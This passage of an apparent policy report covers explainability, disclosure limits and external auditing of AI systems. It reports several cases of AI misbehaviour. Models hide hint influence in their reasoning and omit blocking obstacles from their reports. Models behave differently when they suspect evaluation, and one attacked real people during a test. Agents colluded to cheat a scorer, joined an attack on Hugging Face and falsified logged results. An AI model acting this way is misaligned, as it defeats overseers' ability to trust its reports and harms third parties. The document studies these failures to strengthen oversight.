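| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

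DeepSeek-R1's rate is nearly twice the one Anthropic found, but the model hasn't necessarily become more honest. Young's hints were easier to mention because they were more explicit, and the model and the standard for judging may also have differed. Even within his study, the choice of judge matters a great deal. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the second method but seventh by Claude's judgment. A search for phrases would count "the professor says B" as an acknowledgement even if the model then gave unrelated reasons for choosing B.

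How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Claude judged that the reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those telling the model that it had given the same answer before. Young cites a different experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A regulator who tested only outrageous hints would overestimate how often the model acknowledges hints in general, especially if the model recognised them as a test.

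The last column of the table is the most worrying for people affected by a decision, because they often see only the final answer. Across all 12 models, hint words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of final answers. These figures show that a company can't treat the final answer as a summary of everything that influenced it. They don't establish Young's suggestion that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, since the models were told to select one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

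*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the whole method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to notice a good argument for the answer, and the model might then base its answer on that argument. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation. However, the evidence comes from three small models, and someone asking why the answer changed would still want to know about the hint.

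Researchers can avoid this dispute by applying the basic test to the reasoning itself. They cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need that part of the reasoning. Earlier tests of this kind on Claude models gave results that varied widely by task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, and links the reasoning's influence on the answer to the difficulty of the task. It summarises wider evidence that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but far from perfect. Their reasoning can still help someone looking for misconduct, since a written plan to cheat is useful evidence even if the model often leaves such plans out.

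Newer models do not necessarily report problems in their work more fully. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that in two of its tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who asked for a summary of five contracts might not learn that the model could open only four. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduce the problem. A business that builds its own product on these models may not get the same benefit.

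### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model computes by studying its internal activity, which could in principle settle whether a written explanation is true. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached this correct answer, it gave an unfaithful explanation, describing the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

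The same researchers reported in March 2025 that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. Better tools may now cover more, but large language models remain hard to explain even with simpler methods. Sarpong and Commey call attributing a language model's output to parts of its input "largely an open problem", partly because nobody has settled whether the explanation should be about words, passages or whole documents.

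As of late 2026, a developer can reasonably use interpretability in a regulatory filing to support a narrow claim, such as that a particular internal feature contributes to a model's refusals of a certain kind of request. To test that claim, the developer should switch the feature off and report whether the refusals stop. The same evidence can't establish that a model has no hidden aims or never relies on race, because hidden aims or a reliance on race might exist in the part of the model that nobody has traced.

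A regulator should also ask how many attempts failed. If a method can explain only a quarter of the prompts it is tried on, three convincing examples in a filing may be the only successes from twelve attempts. The filing should state how the developer chose the prompts, how many it studied, how many it could explain and which version of the model it used.

### What a rule can demand

A rule can make a company disclose how far its explanations can be trusted, even though no rule can guarantee a faithful explanation for every model. The company should first name the method it used and the settings. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for researchers that someone drafting a rule could adapt. It includes the exact output under study, the reference case, the treatment of missing facts, the result of a faithfulness or stability test, and the method's known failures. A regulator or an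 expert acting for a customer needs all this information, but a letter to the customer can leave some of it out.

The company should then report its faithfulness tests and justify its choice of test before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could run several and publish the most flattering. For an employer that uses a model to reject job applicants, the report might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

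We explain rejections with SHAP and compare each applicant with the average applicant we invited to interview. Each explanation names three facts. In September we tested 1,000 real explanations on the model we use for hiring. We first changed the three facts to match those of a similar applicant we had invited. The model still rejected the applicant in 130 cases. We then restored those facts and changed all the others to match the similar applicant. The model accepted the applicant in 90 cases, so those explanations had left out something important. Forty explanations failed both tests, so 180 of the 1,000 failed at least one.

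A regulator learns much more from this than from the claim that "our explanations are accurate". Pass rates may still differ between groups, so the employer should break down the 820 failures by characteristics such as age and sex where it lawfully holds that information.

Finally, the rule should require the company to say when it has no reliable explanation. The employer can run both tests on each explanation before sending the rejection letter, and leave out the 18% that fail. It should not replace them with a fluent paragraph from a language model, which would be harder to test and might well be more convincing.

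Telling an applicant only that no explanation exists does not help them, so the rule also has to specify what happens next. The employer could use a readable model for such cases, or have a recruiter consider the application without seeing the model's answer and give their own reasons. If it can do neither, it should not use the model to reject people.

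## Deciding what may be withheld from the public

An employer can leave test results out of a rejection letter without harm, as long as anyone who needs them can get them on request. Secrecy is different because outsiders can't get the information even if they ask. Companies usually justify it by citing trade secrets, security, the risk that people will game the system, or personal data, each of which is sometimes a good reason. A drafter should ask what harm disclosure would do, what evidence there is that such harm happens, and how little a company could withhold and still prevent it.

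### Trade secrets

A competitor who learns how a model works can cheaply copy what took years to develop, and companies may then invest less. Explanations alone can make this copying possible. The phone company's letter revealed its formula because the formula was so simple. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) shows that outsiders can also use counterfactuals to build faithful copies of black box models.

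We can picture a model's decisions as a map of all possible applicants, with a border between those it accepts and those it refuses. Someone trying to copy the model learns from a plain yes or no only which side of the border one applicant is on. The closest counterfactual, meaning the smallest change that would alter the decision, gives them a point on the border itself. The shortest line from the applicant to the border meets it at a right angle, so they also learn which way the border runs at that point. If the border is straight, one counterfactual is enough to draw all of it.

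Models with curved borders take more work to copy. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, copied small neural networks trained on four sets of data about people, such as their income or credit record. With 400 queries, their copies agreed with the originals on 94% to 99% of test cases, compared with 89% to 92% for the earlier method. Both methods used counterfactuals, so these figures don't show how much more counterfactuals help a copier than plain yes-or-no answers do.

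A phone customer gets only one letter, but a competitor could collect 400 from an online form that answers instantly. The company should therefore limit bulk queries before it considers withholding explanations from everyone. Blurring the counterfactuals is less dependable than this. In a test on home loan data with 200 queries, one way of generating more realistic counterfactuals cut the copied model's agreement with the original from 96% to 82%, but another left it at 96%. Such counterfactuals also tend to lie well beyond the decision boundary, so the company would tell applicants they need a bigger change than they do.

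These experiments have little bearing on large language models, which have no single border between yes and no. Competitors copy them by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some prompts were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, step by step. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

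A model's written reasoning is useful for training other models, so some developers show users only a short summary of it. Withholding the full reasoning makes answers harder to check and may not stop copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that reconstruct detailed reasoning from a question, its answer and, where available, the summary. Other models improved substantially when trained on these reconstructions. A compromise is to reword the reasoning so that people can still follow it but models learn less from it. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), rewording had a fairly small effect, lowering a copying model's score on a mathematics competition from 54.17 to 46.88.

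A developer of a large model has some reason to hide the model's reasoning, and a stronger reason to hide its weights and training methods. It has hardly any trade-secret reason to hide how many people tested the model or what they found, because that information would hardly help a competitor train one. A company that uses a credit model can usually keep the exact weights from the public, but it should disclose which facts the model uses and how often the model is wrong. If the company wants to withhold more from an applicant, an authority or court should decide whether it may, as the Court of Justice required in CK's case.

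### Security

Some disclosures would show attackers where a system is weak. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

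The two companies did publish what other organisations need to respond. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency, NIST. Both companies urged a faster move to those standards and plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. A bank can plan the same switch without knowing how the attacks work.

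Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little security reason to hide them. Publishing them also let others check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check. A machine-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

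The public can't check the December findings in either way. Partial disclosure also caused confusion. The US government referred to the discoveries on December 2, three days before the companies explained them, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. A joint explanation on the first day might have prevented some of this.

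Withholding the methods still seems right, because replacing cryptography across the internet takes a long time and publication would help attackers at once. But secrecy gives only temporary protection. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may too. The secrecy should therefore end on a set date or under a stated condition, such as when critical systems have finished switching to new cryptography. The joint statement includes no such date or condition.

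Developers can make the same distinction between results and methods when reporting safety tests. An attacker gains nothing useful from reading that testers obtained working attack code for 6 of 300 tasks, but could reuse the prompts that produced it. The developer should publish the numbers and withhold the prompts until its filters block them.

### Gaming

Suppose a bank flags every transfer of €1,000 or more for a fraud check. Of 100 fraudulent transfers, 80 are that large, so the rule catches them. If the bank then publishes the rule and the fraudsters split 60 of those 80 transfers into sums below €1,000, the rule catches only 20.

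Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, a paper published at a conference in 2016, analyse this problem as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule, *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. The Contestant, whose true record is *x*, can change it to *y* at a cost, and picks the *y* that makes this as large as possible:

> f(y) − cost of changing x to y

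The Contestant gains 2 by turning a refusal into an acceptance, so it changes the record only if that costs less than 2. The Jury wants to give the altered record the decision that the true record deserved. It moves first, so it has to choose a rule that will still work after the Contestant responds to it.

Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book is a loss of 0.05 to parents on the scale above. Parents will buy up to 39 books to get a child in, but not 40. The school can therefore publish a minimum of 139. A family with 100 books buys 39 more and gets in, while a family with 99 would need 40 and gives up. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, even though everyone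 knows the rule.

This forces every family with between 100 and 138 books to buy some it doesn't need. If buying books is a smaller sacrifice for rich parents, the rule will also let in some of their children by mistake. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to design near-optimal rules when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books, but proved that the problem is computationally intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to finding rules that only have to be better than similar rules. These are worst-case results, so a particular bank may still find a good rule.

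Often it can do so by choosing facts that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a malware link defeats the purpose of the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and with inaccurate estimates of how hard gaming would be. The bank could add up everything a customer sends to one recipient in a month, so that splitting a transfer no longer helps. It could also check more transfers at random. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats the risk of an audit as a tool that designers of such rules have neglected.

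Secrecy protects the bank less than it may expect. A fraudster who can see which transfers the bank stops could find any whole-euro threshold up to €2,000 with eleven test transfers, by halving the remaining range each time. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" for this reason, and because rules leak. A bank can also disclose a range of possible rules, for example that the threshold is somewhere between €500 and €2,000. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies such partial disclosure and proves that choosing the best set of rules to reveal is computationally hard in general.

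Publishing how a scoring system uses a fact helps when people can change that fact only by really improving. If a phone company announces that each missed payment lowers a customer's score by 40 points, some customers will start paying on time, which is what the company wants. Nobody can game a fact they can't change, such as their age. A company that cites gaming as a reason for secrecy should therefore review its inputs one at a time and withhold details only of those that people can easily fake. Regulators should follow the same principle when they test AI models. They can publish the standards a model must meet and keep the test questions secret, so that developers can't train a model to pass by memorising the answers.

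### Personal data

Explanations and test records can expose other people. Dissanayake and Dutta cite research on two kinds of attack. In membership inference, an outsider works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which reveals that person's illness if everyone in the data had the same one. In a linkage attack, an outsider matches details in an explanation to a real person.

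One method that Dissanayake and Dutta tested illustrates the second attack, because it uses the most similar accepted applicant as the counterfactual. A refused customer might get a letter saying that the company would have accepted a 34-year-old nurse on her street who earns €52,000, and she may know the nurse. The company can avoid this by using invented profiles and checking that none matches a real customer.

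Statistics can also reveal information about individuals. If only three people from a village applied and the company refused all three, publishing the village's refusal rate reveals each applicant's result to their neighbours. The company should merge small groups until the figures no longer identify anyone. Privacy does not justify withholding refusal rates for large groups or keeping applicants from seeing their own data.

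### Three levels of access

A rule can ease most of these conflicts by setting different levels of disclosure for different audiences. It can require a summary for the public, a full file for the regulator, and access to the system itself for auditors, who need to test whether the file is accurate.

| System | Public summary | Regulator's file | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model tested for hacking ability | Tasks, successes, testers' hours and the limit set beforehand | Full results, including the prompts that worked | Repeating the test and trying new prompts |
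| Credit model | Facts used, the effect of each, and error rates by group | Formula or weights, cut-offs and comparison groups | Running altered applications |
| Fraud detection | Kinds of data used, and how often it stops honest customers | Exact thresholds | Past cases, without names |

The regulator's file will attract thieves, so officials should inspect the most dangerous material, such as an unpublished attack on cryptography, at the company instead of keeping a copy. Businesses that build on a model need their own version of the file. Under the EU code's transparency chapter, they should receive the documentation within 14 days unless there is a legitimate reason for delay, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

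### Redaction and officials' duty of confidence

California's law, the EU code and China's 2022 provisions each divide information differently between the public and officials. The table draws on *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the code's safety chapter as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Toner and colleagues' translation of the Chinese provisions.

| | California SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter | China's 2022 provisions |
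|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | The developer's documents, with any redactions | A summary, where necessary, with sensitive parts removed | Text that the company proposes in its filing |
| Accepted reasons for omissions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information | None listed |
| Duty to mark and justify omissions | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | None stated | None stated |
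| Full version | The developer keeps it for five years | The AI Office receives it, except for redactions that national security law requires | The regulator receives the filing |
| Officials' duty of confidence | Only staff who need to know may see reports on internal use, which are exempt from public records requests | Confidentiality under Article 78 of the AI Act | Article 29 forbids disclosing, selling or illegally providing commercial secrets and personal information |

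Under California's SB 53, readers can see that something is missing and why. But the developer does not have to send the state the unredacted version, so officials may know no more than the public about whether a redaction was necessary. Under the EU code, the AI Office can compare the full report with the public summary, but ordinary readers may not notice that anything is gone. A drafter should require both marked redactions, as California does, and an unredacted copy for the regulator, as the EU does.

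Article 29 matters because companies will withhold information from officials if they expect leaks. It covers every organization and person taking part in security assessments, supervision and inspections, which should include any outside agency that tests chatbots for the CAC. However, the provisions set penalties only for companies, so a company harmed by a leak would have to rely on other Chinese laws. The provisions also protect companies' secrets without giving the public any way to challenge what a company left out.

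The public can still learn something from confidential reports. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must write an annual report with combined, anonymised details of the safety incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a great deal to keep them anonymous.

### Recognising an abusive claim

An official who receives a claim of secrecy can test it with a few questions:

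- Who would misuse the information, and how? "Commercially sensitive" is not an answer, but "a competitor could rebuild our scoring formula from these weights" is.
- Could that person already get it from public documents or a few cheap queries?
- Would a smaller omission prevent the harm?
- Did the company publish the same kind of information when it was flattering? A developer that printed its refusal rate last year and calls it a secret this year probably has a worse one.
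- When will the harm end, and will the company publish then?
- Will the company show the information to a regulator bound to secrecy? If it refuses, it may be more worried about the regulator than about competitors.

The December statement does well on most of these questions for the methods it withholds, but the withheld dates are harder to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", which nobody can check without knowing when they found them. Exact dates might help a rival work out which model made the discoveries, and so what it would need to repeat them. That could justify keeping the dates from the public for a while, but an official with a duty of confidence should see them.

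SB 53 allows only redactions that are "necessary", but a developer that redacts an embarrassing result runs little risk unless someone reads the unredacted original. A regulator could check a random sample of redactions each year, order companies to restore anything they had no good reason to remove, and publish how often each company received such an order.

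## Checking that developers' disclosures are true

An official can't tell whether a safety report is true just by reading it, even if nothing is redacted. The imaginary system card discussed earlier reported that ten professional testers obtained attack code from the release version of a model for 6 of 300 tasks. An employee may have copied the number wrongly. The developer may have run the test three times and reported the best run, or tested a version with stricter filters than customers get. Even if every word is accurate, the model may have behaved differently in the test than it does with customers, because the test was easy to recognise.

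*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, asks developers to make verifiable claims, which other people can assess against evidence. "Our safeguards are robust" is not verifiable because nobody could show it to be false. A test result such as "6 of 300" is verifiable if someone outside the company can get the test records. As in O'Neill's distinction, providing such evidence is not the same as being trustworthy, since a developer could prove that it tests its models badly.

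### Sign-off, penalties and whistleblowers

The cheapest check is to have a named executive sign the report. After the accounting fraud at Enron, the US Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. An executive who has to sign will usually ask for the evidence first, which may uncover a miscopied number. A signature doesn't help if the executive already knows about unreported test runs, or if nobody in the company has noticed a mistake. It works better when the executive has to certify specific facts, such as that the developer tested the version it released and reported every run.

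Penalties for false statements, such as SB 53's fines of up to $1 million, make lying more expensive only for developers that expect to be caught, and they don't help detect lies. Suppose a developer gains $20 million by filing a false report that lets it release a model a month early, and the chance of discovery is one in ten. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable. If the chance were one in two, the fine would only have to exceed $40 million. Legislators who can't agree on huge fines should therefore focus on detecting false reports.

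Employees are often the most likely to discover a lie, because some of them ran the tests. SB 53 protects those who report breaches, and the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report infringements of the Act. These protections help only if someone has noticed a problem and is willing to report it, and in a team of six, the developer can easily guess who did. Contracts can also keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. A rule should make such terms unenforceable against anyone who reports to a regulator, and should protect people whose reports turn out to be wrong if they reasonably believed them.

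### Auditing documents

An auditor can compare the report with the records behind it, including the dated test plan, the list of runs and the model's version number. This would catch a report that names the wrong version or gives a wrong number. The comparison may also reveal information that changes how much weight a test deserves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" before GPT-5's release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading.

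Because the company supplies the documents, an auditor looking for unreported runs should ask for records that the testing team doesn't control, such as the company's log of computing time. If one run takes about 2,000 hours of computing and the log shows 6,000, the auditor can ask what the other 4,000 were used for.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, shows how little compulsory audits can achieve when nobody checks them. The law applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

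The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio:

> impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer has to publish that number, but the law sets no minimum ratio for continuing to use the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also lets the auditor decide what access and evidence to ask for.

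Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that considers the tool's score one factor among several can publish nothing, and outsiders can't check whether the employer is right.

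The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had hardly used the city's technology office, which could have helped it read the audits.

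The choice of companies was a bigger flaw. All 32 came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the review could not have found a company that had failed to publish one when required. The department relied on complaints to find those companies, but the city's hotline sent 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the wrong place. It told one caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but that is what one would expect if most complaints never reached it.

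The agency accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. The recommendations it declined included the one it most needed, a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, which it rejected for lack of resources. A drafter can make this work cheaper by requiring any employer that considers itself exempt to file a one-page statement of its reasons. An official could then check fifty randomly chosen statements each year.

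### What outside testers can find

Testing a system is a stronger check than reading about it, because a developer can't dispute an answer that its own model has given. Most outside tests of the leading models have relied on black-box access, in which the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Chinese officials question chatbots this way before launch. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access with deeper kinds of access. The last column of the table applies the paper's categories to the claim about 300 hacking tasks.

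| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | Repeat the 300 tasks and invent new ones |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | See how close a refusal came to being an answer |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, with permission to retrain | Compute stronger attacks, and retrain a copy to see whether refusals conceal a skill |
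| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documents and internal test results | Look for unreported runs, and aim new tests at known weak points |

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why querying a model is not enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so they have to guess which ones matter and will tend to miss rare failures. The auditor also can't test the model apart from its filters. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, the model may look harmless, even though anyone who stole the weights could get those answers by running it without the filter. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

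An auditor with white-box access can see how each change to a prompt affects the model's internal calculations, and can use this to search for a successful attack systematically instead of by trial and error. Retraining reveals more, because an auditor who trains away a model's refusals can see what it is capable of without them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit because it works on any kind of system, carries less risk of leaks and examines the product itself. The argument is reasonable for a hiring tool, where an auditor can learn a lot by running the same application under a man's name and a woman's. It is much weaker for a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability, since a model that doesn't show the ability on one set of prompts might still show it on another.

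Developers worry that auditors will leak their models' weights. Casper's team suggests letting auditors run their own programs on the model through an interface that prevents copying, or having them work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Neither option requires new technology, and companies in other industries already let auditors see confidential information under strict contracts.

### When a model recognises the test

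An accurate measurement can still be misleading. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the official laboratory test and cut emissions during it. The laboratory figures were correct, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

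A language model can produce a similar gap without the developer intending it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran alignment evaluations on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 to see whether it behaved as intended. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

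This could make a true test report misleading. Suppose a developer accurately reports that a model misbehaved in none of 200 tests. If all the tests were informative, a reader could be 95% confident that the model would misbehave in fewer than about 1.5% of similar situations. But if the model identified 192 of them (96%) as likely tests, and behaved well in those only for that reason, just eight informative tests remain. Eight clean results are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a misbehaviour rate as high as 31%.

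A model may suspect a test and still do exactly what it would have done anyway, so assuming that every suspicion changed its behaviour gives the worst case. Anthropic tried to identify when suspicion did change behaviour by having an investigator with interpretability tools examine the model's internal activity. It found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company's system card gives hardly any estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is right, because readers need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to adjust the published results.

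A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may also act recklessly because it expects no real consequences. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, the earlier Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) accepts that when a model believes it is in a simulation, it is harder to know whether it would do the same in ordinary use. But it advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, partly because some models also state that they are in a simulation when they are not being tested. Bad results therefore deserve more weight than good ones when a model suspects a test.

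A disclosure rule can require developers to report how often the model showed signs of suspecting a test, and to give the results with and without those cases. That comparison is flawed because the most obvious tests may also be the most extreme. Developers would learn more by giving the model a crude version and a realistic version of the same situation and reporting the difference in its behaviour. They can also search records of real use for the same misbehaviour, much as the researchers in West Virginia tested cars on the road.

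### Inspecting models and logs

Records of what a model did outside a planned test are harder to stage, and an inspector who can read them can answer questions that a questionnaire can't. The best recent example followed an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and said in advance that they would publish the terms of their engagement (OpenAI (2026)).

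Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes the work under the same title. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and could talk to staff. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer, and they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Outsiders would have had much less reason to believe these findings if OpenAI's employees had reported them.

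The investigation had severe limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation as July 7 to 13, though agents had been using such boards in training since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and could not vouch for it. They also could not question the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to that model too.

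Logs also have weaknesses. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded result of a command. The fakes that Greenblatt's team found were obvious trial runs, and the team saw no successful change to the master record. Even so, a rule should require developers to store logs where their models can't write to them. The volume of logs is another problem. In passages quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, METR says that it relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, mostly on one that had played a small part in the incident. In one case, the AI's summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Using another company's model, at least for a sample, would have been a sensible precaution.

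Some of those readers refuse to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and could decline to invite the team again. The first complaint goes too far, since the report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. The second is harder to answer. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied computing worth about $400,000 and controlled the team's access. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

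Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, including their source code, without the provider's invitation. It can do this when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk. A company could not limit such an inspection to a week of its choosing, although the Commission still needs people able to carry it out.

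### Outside audits at the end of 2026

For now, the United States relies on companies' promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House that by December 31, 2026, they will hire an external auditor, form internal safety teams and announce how they will introduce technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from a quarterly phone call to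 full access to a company's logs.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. On-site evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill for access, but they might grow too friendly with its staff, so a regulator would have to rotate them.

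### Who should pay auditors, and who qualifies

Most auditors are paid by the company they audit, which can replace them if it dislikes their findings. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo and colleagues, 2013). Auditors hired by the plants regularly reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, it is unclear how much the change in payment alone contributed. A legislature could still adopt all these changes together, with developers paying a levy and the regulator choosing the auditor.

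Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want alternatives to payment by the audited company. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose all financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait a set period before moving between auditing and jobs at developers. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. Their proposals would also restrict those organisations, which makes this interest less worrying.

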